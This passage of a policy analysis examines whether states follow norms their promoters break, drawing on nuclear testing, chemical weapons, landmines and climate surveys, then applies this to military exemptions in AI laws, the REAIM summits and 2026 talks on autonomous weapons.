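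Other explanations for this restraint have little to do with whether the nuclear powers keep their word. Scheinman lists wide support for the norm itself, cooperation among the major powers, and American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. A research overview by Gartzke and Kroenig cites work by Bleek and Lorber, who found that such promises reduce the incentive to build a bomb. Some countries made their restraint conditional on a neighbour's. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites without waiting for the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm.

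Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* sorts the arguments about whether disarmament would add anything into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center explains that most critics see no link, because they think other factors drive countries to seek the bomb. In the rule, their view means that r is zero. Some critics fear that American disarmament would weaken the guarantees to allies and push them towards weapons of their own. For those allies r would be negative, meaning that a promoter that followed its own norm would make them less likely to comply.

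Critics also point out that the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals deeply without any visible increase in support for non-proliferation. This is a weak test of whether disarmament wins support, because both kept thousands of warheads and few other governments would have called that disarmament. Also, no one can observe what support would have been without the cuts.

Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament will tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but will not solve the regime's problems alone, because many other factors affect states' decisions. He reached this conclusion by comparing arguments, so it does not include an estimate of how large the effect is. It is also mainly about support for the regime, which a country can withhold even if it does not want a bomb. Such a country may refuse to accept stricter inspections or to join sanctions on others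 while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. If a leading AI state broke its own testing rule, other governments might likewise keep testing at home but decline to help it tighten or enforce the rule.

### The last 2% of America's chemical weapons

In negotiations on a global chemical weapons ban, the United States proposed to destroy 98% of its stockpile within eight years of the treaty taking effect and keep the other 2% until every country capable of making such weapons had joined. The reserve would have let it retaliate in kind if a state outside the treaty attacked it with chemical weapons, according to *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, a May 1991 report in The Christian Science Monitor.

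The promoter was therefore a conditional complier itself. Its demand also gave others a reason to hold back, since any country could claim to need a reserve as long as the United States had one. Suppose two states will each comply only if they think the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If each puts that chance at 40%, both will refuse, even though both would prefer a complete ban.

President George H. W. Bush gave up the reserve on 13 May 1991. He promised that the United States would destroy its whole stockpile within ten years of the treaty taking effect and would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. He hoped this would "spur other nations to commit themselves equally", according to the statement published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. Talks among 39 countries resumed in Geneva two days later and produced an agreed text in September 1992. The treaty took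 effect in 1997, and 193 countries eventually joined.

The timing fits the rule, but several other things changed in the same period. Bush (1991) began *Statement on Chemical Weapons* with the Gulf War, which had just reminded governments that Iraq might use such weapons. A year earlier, as *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons* recounts, Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed to stop production and cut their stocks by 80%, with inspectors from each country watching. Negotiators also had to settle how short-notice inspections would work. The treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, which raised s for any country with a chemical industry.

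Dropping the reserve was probably necessary for a complete ban, because a treaty that let one country keep its weapons would not have been complete, but it is much less likely to have been sufficient. The United States also gave up fairly little, since it had other ways to retaliate. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, however, argued at the time that the decision would leave the country exposed to chemical attack, and urged Bush to reverse it.

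The treaty's later history suggests that other states can forgive a promoter that falls behind. The United States missed its extended 2012 deadline and destroyed its last chemical weapons only in July 2023, six years after Russia announced that it had finished. No member left the treaty over the delay. International inspectors could see that the destruction was going ahead, so other governments had little reason to lower their estimate of x.

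### The nuclear test ban

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Yet the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so it has complied with the treaty without ratifying it.

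Other countries have mostly matched US conduct on nuclear testing, despite the US failure to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Since it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, and none of them had signed. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026) reported that 179 countries had ratified the treaty by September 2026, but nine of the 44 whose ratification is required for it to enter into force had not.

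Russia, one of the nine, ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin presented this as mirroring the American position, and Russian officials added that Russia would not test unless the United States did so first. Russia thus made both its ratification and its compliance depend on the United States doing the same. But the Senate's vote was already 24 years old, so it cannot explain why Russia acted in 2023. The war in Ukraine and Moscow's wish to put pressure on the governments arming Kyiv explain that better.

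Self-interest may also explain much of the restraint. In *Experts* (Losey 2025), specialists agreed that other countries would test if the United States did, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The country with the most data from past tests has the least to learn from another test and the most to lose if every country resumes testing. For the United States, s may therefore exceed c if its own tests would lead others to test. China carried out far fewer tests than the United States, so it gives up more by abstaining.

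In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secretly testing nuclear weapons, which both deny, and threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis". Washington later alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said in October 2026 that the seismic data were inconclusive and that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. A state that complies only if others do acts on what it believes they are doing, so a false accusation could end the moratorium just as a real test could. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as warning that any resumption of testing would "risk triggering reciprocal tests".

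The treaty provides for inspections at short notice, but only once it takes effect, and the United States has helped to prevent that by not ratifying it. Without inspections, the monitoring network may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake. Inspections could therefore settle the accusation the United States has made.

Both governments may be looking for a substitute. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. A week earlier, the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, in what it called a "nonproliferation experiment" (NNSA, 2026). AI has no worldwide network of sensors, so a government that suspected a rival of secretly training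 a powerful model would have even less evidence to check its suspicion against.

### The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of such missiles, and invited other countries to make the same pledge. The UN General Assembly backed the pledge in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made it, including every member of the European Union.

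The promoter had gone first and complied with its own norm, so x was high. But none of the 36 followers had destroyed a satellite, and few had any prospect of doing so. They gave up almost nothing by complying. Besides the United States, only Russia, China and India had destroyed satellites in tests. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution, India abstained, and none of them took the pledge. Russia and China objected that it left existing weapons in place, and wanted a treaty on weapons in space instead.

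If these three states had been waiting only for American restraint, the pledge should have persuaded them. Either they would have had to give up too much, or the American offer was too small. The United States had shown in 2008 that it could shoot down a satellite, so it gave up little by not doing so again, and the pledge did not cover other ways of attacking satellites. It also has more satellites at risk from debris than any other country, which would justify the pledge even if no one else followed.

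China, India and Russia carried out no more destructive tests in the rest of 2022, 2023 or 2024. The pledge may have had nothing to do with this. Debris threatens their own satellites and crews, and such tests were already rare before 2022. China's came in 2007, India's in 2019 and Russia's in 2021, so a few years without another would be expected even without the pledge.

An American pledge to slow AI development could have a similar result. Dozens of countries without leading developers might sign up within a year, but their signatures would be almost no evidence of whether China would slow down too.

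### Landmines and the neighbour who never joined

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 landmine ban, yet more than 160 countries joined. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argues that such a treaty can change what governments consider acceptable, even among powerful states that reject it. American conduct gives this some support. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and hardly used any after the 1991 Gulf War. But successive presidents have loosened and tightened the policy, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine.

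Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty gained more than they lost by giving up mines. A country that expects no invasion gains little from mines, which go on killing its own farmers and children long after a war ends. Members with mined land could also hope for foreign help in clearing it. The treaty may therefore have spread because most members gave up little by joining, which explains its spread just as well as the campaign's moral force does.

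The risks of complying can change. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments said the threat to their security had grown. Canada and Norway, two of the ban's leading promoters, had complied throughout, so their inconsistency cannot explain the withdrawals. Russia had never joined the treaty or promoted the norm, and it had laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

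The rule therefore needs correcting, because the compliance that matters most to a state may be that of a neighbour it fears, and even a perfectly consistent promoter can do little about that. This still does not fully explain the withdrawals, because Russia was also outside the treaty when Finland and Poland joined it in 2012. After 2022, the expected harm from facing an invasion without mines rose. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so governments facing the same neighbour can reach different decisions.

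Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often take the mine ban as a model, but a country that gives up such weapons will watch its likely enemies more closely than it watches the treaty's sponsors. For most norms on AI development, the two roles overlap. China watches the United States as both a promoter of norms and its main rival, so American inconsistency should matter more to China than Canada's conduct on mines mattered to Finland.

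### What the public thinks when other countries pollute

Researchers have run experiments in climate policy, but not in arms control, on whether people want their country to do its share only if others do. Cutting emissions resembles slowing AI in that each country bears the burden of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit.

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) begins with surveys from 26 countries. In the United States and twelve European countries, an average of 79% wanted their side to do as much as it could even if others did less, while 21% wanted to do just as much as others. In a World Bank survey of 16 mostly developing countries, 86% favoured action whether or not other governments reached an agreement, and 8% wanted to act only if others did. People who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to act alone as people who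 did not.

Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults what their country should do in five situations, ranging from a large fall in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large rise. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to +100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall if other countries burned more. Some respondents wanted the United States to do the same, but about as many wanted it to make up for the increase.

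A separate question described a country that had said five years earlier it would cut its fossil fuel use but had then sharply increased it. Half the respondents read that the country had promised the cut in a treaty.

| What the United States should do | Said it would cut | Signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade | 37% | 51% |
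| Nothing | 19% | 11% |

Almost no respondents wanted to answer a broken promise by breaking the norm too, but many wanted to punish the offender in other ways, especially if it had signed a treaty. A promoter that breaks a promise to slow down may therefore face sanctions or public criticism before other states copy it. The sample came from an online marketplace for small jobs and was 53% Democratic, although Republicans reacted in much the same way.

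In 2019 Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested the effect of failed commitments more directly in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, with 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Some respondents read about changes in coal consumption at home and abroad. Each respondent then chose five times between two possible climate agreements, which varied in features such as cost, legal force and which large polluters took part.

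News of rising coal consumption abroad did little to change respondents' preferences. In one comparison, learning that Britain was burning more coal cut support for the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points, but support stayed above 75%. Chinese respondents hardly reacted. Americans who read that China's consumption had risen became more eager to include China in an agreement.

The design might not have revealed whether bad news made both agreements less attractive, because respondents had to pick one of the two. Burning less coal also cleans the local air, which gives a country a reason to do it even if others don't, but Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer doubt that this biased the results. Most Chinese respondents who read that their own country's consumption had risen misunderstood the information, but excluding those who failed the comprehension check did not significantly change the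 results.

Later work finds a larger role for other countries' behaviour. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. When only their own country would introduce it, 53% approved, which is not clearly a majority given sampling error. When other major economies would do the same, 59% approved. Among respondents who read that the tax would prevent most of the damage from climate change, other countries' participation raised approval from 57% to 62%. Among those who read that it would prevent only a little, participation made almost no difference.

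A companion experiment found that people also care about costs in other countries. The Engineer's *Public more likely to support climate action if other countries commit* reports that a rise in monthly costs at home cut support by seven points if carbon prices stayed low abroad, and by about five if other industrialised countries also chose high costs. Joint participation therefore reduced the loss of support by less than a third.

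These results conflict less than they seem to. The Americans in the 2013 study also became more willing to act when others acted, and they mostly did not give up when others failed. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) reports an experiment that found the same asymmetry in China and the United States, although whether people responded in kind to rising emissions abroad depended on which country was responsible and on what their own country had done before. Support seems to rise fairly reliably when others show restraint, but to fall only sometimes when they don't.

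Actual withdrawals have done little damage to public support in other countries so far. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026), Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe their survey of Argentines about the Paris climate agreement, which the United States was leaving for the second time. News of the American exit slightly lowered respondents' concern about the climate but did not meaningfully change their support for the agreement. Respondents who read that Argentina itself might leave became less supportive. Other governments have not rushed to follow the United States either. In July 2025, China and the European Union promised to strengthen their climate targets, according to USC Dornsife. Both sell clean technology and want to import less fuel, which may explain the promise better than loyalty to the agreement does.

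Two differences will probably make governments' cooperation on AI depend more on what other states do than these respondents' support for climate action did. First, a country that cuts emissions alone gets cleaner air and does not usually fear that its rival will gain a military advantage, but with AI a government would fear falling behind a military rival. Second, governments bargain harder than their voters. Tingley and Tomz observe that the major emitters have offered substantial cuts only if others make similar ones, although most of their citizens say they would act anyway. They suggest that interest groups or the hope of winning concessions may be the reason, and a government would have both of those reasons to hold out on AI too.

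## Military exemptions in AI rules

Governments worry most about falling behind a rival in military power, and the main AI rules apply least to military systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both exclude these systems. The United States wrote separate principles for military AI in 2023, but they are not legally binding. If inconsistency stops norms from spreading, we should expect governments that dislike rules on military AI to be quick to cite these gaps.

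### What the texts leave out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries.

The scope of the exemption depends on the word "exclusively", which the Act's preamble explains. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must follow the Act. An army's use of that system for defence is exempt, whether or not the system has been modified. Police who later use a system built for the army are covered by the Act.

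The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 treats armies and intelligence agencies differently. It excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention altogether. A country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect national security, such as intelligence work, but may choose to do so. This exemption is given on the understanding that those activities still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

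The American Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, by contrast, applies only to armed forces. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it agree that militaries should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

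The declaration's current status is hard to establish because it has no legal force, so a new administration can stop acting on it without formally withdrawing. In February 2026 the United States declined to endorse a summit text with similar principles, and the Pentagon's AI strategy that year emphasizes speed. Yet in September American diplomats at the UN still spoke of "the necessity for control and human judgment", and proposed that governments tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons.

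### Why lawmakers exempt defence

One argument is that the lawmakers had no power to regulate military AI. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute has excluded national defence from its work since 1949. The argument holds for the Council of Europe but is less clear for the EU. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security when it orders telecoms companies to hand over data. The AI Act exempts private companies whose systems serve only defence or security purposes, so its drafters arguably excluded more than the treaty required. Even if the EU lacked the power to act, its members could still have passed national laws for their own armies or agreed a treaty with each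 other.

Defenders of the exemption also point out that international humanitarian law already governs armed conflict. It requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Many countries must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, which is a poor fit for weapons designed to destroy.

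But armies also use AI to choose recruits, manage supplies and watch people in peacetime, and international humanitarian law (IHL) offers little guidance on those uses. Even in combat, governments have not settled how the law applies to AI. The United States told the September meeting that it wanted "a further elaboration of how existing IHL rules apply". Because the question is unsettled, Washington wants to keep talking, while supporters of a treaty want the rules written down.

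Secrecy is the most practical argument for exempting military AI. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to register them, keep detailed technical documents and report serious incidents to the authorities. An enemy could learn a lot from these files. That risk justifies restricting access to them, but it hardly justifies skipping tests. The Act already allows a compromise for the police, whose high-risk systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU's database. A government could set up a similar closed procedure for its army, using inspectors with security clearance. Foreign governments would still see nothing, so the procedure might make the army's systems safer without reassuring its rivals.

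### What critics say the exemptions miss

Critics mainly object that military exemptions leave out the most serious uses of AI. Under the AI Act, software that sorts job applications has to meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, while software that recommends targets for an air strike does not. Defenders answer that the laws of war apply to targeting software, and that governments might have blocked an AI law that covered their armies. Nobody can test the claim about governments, but it is plausible. France, for example, has a large arms industry and its own nuclear weapons, so it would have had reason to object.

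Critics also fear that companies and agencies will use the exemption to keep ordinary systems out of the law, since the same model can summarise medical records or intelligence reports. The word "exclusively" limits this risk, because a supplier cannot escape the Act by also selling its system to an army. But if an intelligence agency buys a civilian system and modifies it, the Act does not require anyone to check the modified version. A government could also claim that a surveillance programme was a matter of national security, and secrecy would make that claim hard to verify. The problem is probably worse for surveillance than for weapons, because police and intelligence agencies want similar surveillance tools, while police do not need military technology such as missile guidance.

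The exemption can also spread along with the law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, likewise excludes AI used solely for defence or national security. For a government considering such a law, the exclusion reduces the burden of complying, which is c in the earlier rule. A military exemption may well help a testing norm win formal endorsement abroad, but it also narrows what governments endorse.

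### How the earlier categories apply

| Text | Who may use the limit | Kind of inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Every member state, and any supplier, European or foreign, whose system serves only defence or security | Exemption |
| Council of Europe convention | Every country that joins | Exemption, complete for defence and conditional for national security |
| US declaration of 2023 | Nobody, since the whole text is about armed forces | None if American forces follow it; violation if they have quietly stopped; contestation if Washington openly rejects it |

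Neither European exemption is a double standard as written. An American company that builds a system only for European armies gets the same treatment as a French one, and a country outside Europe that copies the AI Act can copy the exclusion too. However, the exclusion is far more useful to France than to Malta.

An exemption could still lead to a double standard later. A European government would be applying one if it condemned China for fielding a military system without independent tests while no law required such tests of its own army.

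The American case depends on conduct that outsiders can hardly observe, such as whether a particular drone went through the tests the declaration calls for.

### Falling support at the military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible military AI to agree on principles for armed forces. The summits address military uses of AI, which the AI Act excludes. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text.

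| Summit | Governments endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

The first two totals and the record of who signed come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers at a Singaporean institute. It reports 40 endorsements of the third text by late February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 by July. Some governments evidently signed late, so the closing-day figure exaggerates the fall, but at least 15 fewer governments endorsed the third text than the second.

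The timing makes the promoters' exemptions a poor explanation for this. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the Council of Europe opened its convention for signature on 5 September. The Seoul summit began four days later and drew the most endorsements of the three. If governments were refusing to sign because Europeans exempt their own armies, support should have dropped at Seoul.

The list of signatories supports the same conclusion. It includes 22 of the EU's 27 members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing, but they can hardly have been protesting against an exemption that they enjoy themselves. All but Slovakia recently left the landmine ban, and the four that did may be reluctant to accept any limit on their armies or to sign a text that the United States would not. However, Finland also left the ban and still endorsed the text.

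People at the summit gave other reasons. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report, says that 85 countries attended and that several attendees and delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. Uncertainty about that relationship had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements of any kind. The RSIS researchers mention fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Such a dispute can reduce support for a norm even if no one thinks its promoters are hypocrites.

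The text had also become more demanding. It contained 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments and the sharing of information about national oversight, though only "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

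Those two reasons correspond to c and x in the rule for when a state complies. More concrete principles are more burdensome to follow, which raises c, and the absence of the United States and China makes it less likely that the most powerful armies will also follow them, which lowers x. American conduct may therefore have mattered a good deal because it gave other states reason to expect less in return for complying. It is less likely to have mattered as evidence of bad faith, because the United States was no longer promoting the text.

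The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the resolutions in a parallel discussion at the UN General Assembly, to bring the summits' ideas to more countries. The RSIS researchers therefore reject the further explanation that governments had moved their efforts there.

An expert commission set up through the summits had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the governments left this out of the summit's text. The RSIS researchers find the omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks. Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, endorsed the text without the recommendation.

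### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action are the hardest case for the norm that humans must stay in control. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

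On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report after 30 days of meetings over three years. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and calls for control and human judgement so that armies comply with the laws of war. Many governments wanted the report to go further. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, held the following week, Brazil regretted that the final version no longer mentioned the weapons' reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

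Many countries still supported a treaty. In September 2025, 42 countries declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations", and within a year their statement had more than 70 supporters (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In October 2026 seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of talks during 2027 to produce a new protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the discussion, then suggested 30 days over two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

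The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 governments in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported these figures on 16 November, as the review conference that would decide the next step opened in Geneva. Russia blocked the conference's agenda the same day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026).

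Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the following days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part of the plan was in square brackets, which mark words that governments have not agreed on. On Friday and during the night the majority gave way step by step. It first accepted replacing the "protocol" with an instrument that would have binding and non-binding provisions and that governments would presume to be a protocol, and then accepted dropping that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed.

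Governments finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports a two-year extension of the talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

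A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the assembly adopted one five years later. But that mandate called for a convention, while the Geneva mandate calls only for an "instrument". Russia and the United States can also each veto whatever the talks produce.

Løvold blames both countries in his headline and describes both as chipping away at the text, but the specific refusals he reports from the last night are all Russian. The United States made a milder statement than Russia in September. It asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and smaller groups for legal and technical questions, and discussed what would be necessary "to develop an instrument". A government could say all this in good faith or to gain time.

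### The reasons governments gave for refusing

None of 23 national statements at the September meeting, including those of Russia, the United States, China and India, cited a treaty supporter's exemptions or conduct as a reason to refuse binding rules. Some governments could easily have accused the supporters of inconsistency. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, and all three belong to the European Union, whose AI Act exempts military uses.

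Russia argued that existing law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that these weapons bring big advantages, including for compliance with that law. It said it had seen no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions, and it wanted each government to decide for itself how humans should control the weapons. India wanted more time for discussion because the technology is changing quickly. It asked others not to stigmatise the technology and to remember that countries "inhabit different security realities". China asked only for a mandate acceptable to all. Russia disputed the need for new rules and had never promoted them, so its refusal was not inconsistent.

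The Philippines, which supports negotiations, came closest to complaining about unequal treatment. It said that autonomous weapons concern everyone and that governments should not treat them as mainly a matter for the great military powers.

Silence in public statements is limited evidence, because diplomats at a technical meeting tend to be polite and the decisive bargaining in November took place behind closed doors. Governments would also avoid using the European exemption as an excuse here, because complaining about the lack of rules for European armies would support the case for a treaty that supplied them. The complaint would be more useful against a promoter of civilian rules, for example if the EU pressed another country to test the AI in its public services as strictly as the AI Act requires.

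Russia showed that it minds accusations. On the first day of the September meeting, it objected to observers who make "accusatory, politicized statements" about member states and wanted them to speak only on their own specialities, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Observers include campaign groups, which work mainly by embarrassing governments. A government that cared nothing for its reputation would have little reason to spend time silencing them, although the dispute is also a convenient way to delay a conference.

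Singapore gave a more practical reason for caution. It shares the hope for binding rules but doubted that a treaty would work if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink call such states critical states. Supporters of the landmine ban faced a similar choice in 1996, when talks under this same convention produced only partial limits on mines, and they left to write their own treaty. Løvold expects supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to do the same. South Korea, India and even South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them outside the convention.

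### What Britain, France and Germany asked for

The three largest military powers in western Europe took different positions. France and Germany both joined the call to move towards negotiations. UNODA's *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), the version that Brazil and four other countries submitted to the convention's members in November 2025, lists them among the 44 supporters but does not list Britain.

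By September 2026 France and Germany were speaking more cautiously. France said that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations", but recognised that others disagreed and offered to work towards one that everyone could accept. Germany hoped to advance work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not mention negotiations. The two countries had also written a paper with Belgium and Singapore setting out the options for the conference. Brazil called one of these options, continuing discussions under the existing mandate, unacceptable.

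Britain welcomed the experts' report and wanted a new mandate that could "command broad support" and "preserve the consensus". It neither asked for negotiations nor opposed them. This was consistent with its earlier statements. In November 2025 a Foreign Office minister, Stephen Doughty, told Parliament that the convention was the right forum because it is "inclusive, expert and consensus based" (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025). He supported work on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", the wording of the mandate at the time. In a working paper for that month's meeting, Britain called the experts' discussions "constructive and detailed" (UNODA, *CCW MSP 2025 WP.7*, 2025).

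Britain has also proposed rules for autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists draft articles that Britain submitted with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and six others. The articles contain prohibitions and other measures based on existing humanitarian law. Britain's reluctance therefore concerns the legal form and timing of rules more than whether armies need them.

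Campaigners think Britain has fallen short of what its leaders promised. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36, a British group that works on weapons, cites a 2024 speech to the UN in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, warned that armies were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and said Britain would lead again. A year later, 42 countries said they were ready to move towards agreeing such rules, but Britain was not among them.

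The charge has some force, but it does not show that Britain has violated the norm it promotes. Starmer asked for agreed rules without specifying a treaty, and Britain has helped to draft rules. The difficulty is that Britain wants rules on autonomous weapons only from a forum that works by consensus, where Russia has a veto, so it is unlikely to get rules that bind anyone. Britain may reasonably think that a treaty without Russia and the United States would achieve little. It may also find the veto convenient, because it never has to reveal what it would sign.

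Nine days after the Geneva conference ended, Andy Burnham put to MPs a principle of human control that, taken literally, includes weapons. Britain's statements on autonomous weapons leave open whether it would accept an enforceable rule that bound both itself and its rivals. Governments that Burnham invites to join his compact can fairly ask him whether Britain would accept one.

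## Governments that call for AI safety while competing to lead

On 19 November 2026, eleven days before Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always control AI, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. The day after the meeting, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

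The three governments want different things from other countries, although their appeals sound alike. Whether any of them is breaking its own norm depends on what it has asked for.

### The few safety norms Washington promotes

The United States promotes few AI safety norms. On 1 September, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, American officials pressed other members to regulate AI lightly and avoid new rules, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, asked them to adopt the "Carolina Principles". TVBS's *G20科技會議 美敦促各國少干預AI規範* ("US urges G20 countries to intervene less in AI rules") notes that this largely matches what the biggest AI companies want. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington also planned to ask members not to set up new oversight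 bodies. Later that month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Washington promotes a norm against regulation harder than any other, and this is also the norm it most clearly departs from. An executive order of June 2026 is consistent with the norm, since developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release but need no licence. Yet the same government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both measures, and Kerry has called the hold an embargo.

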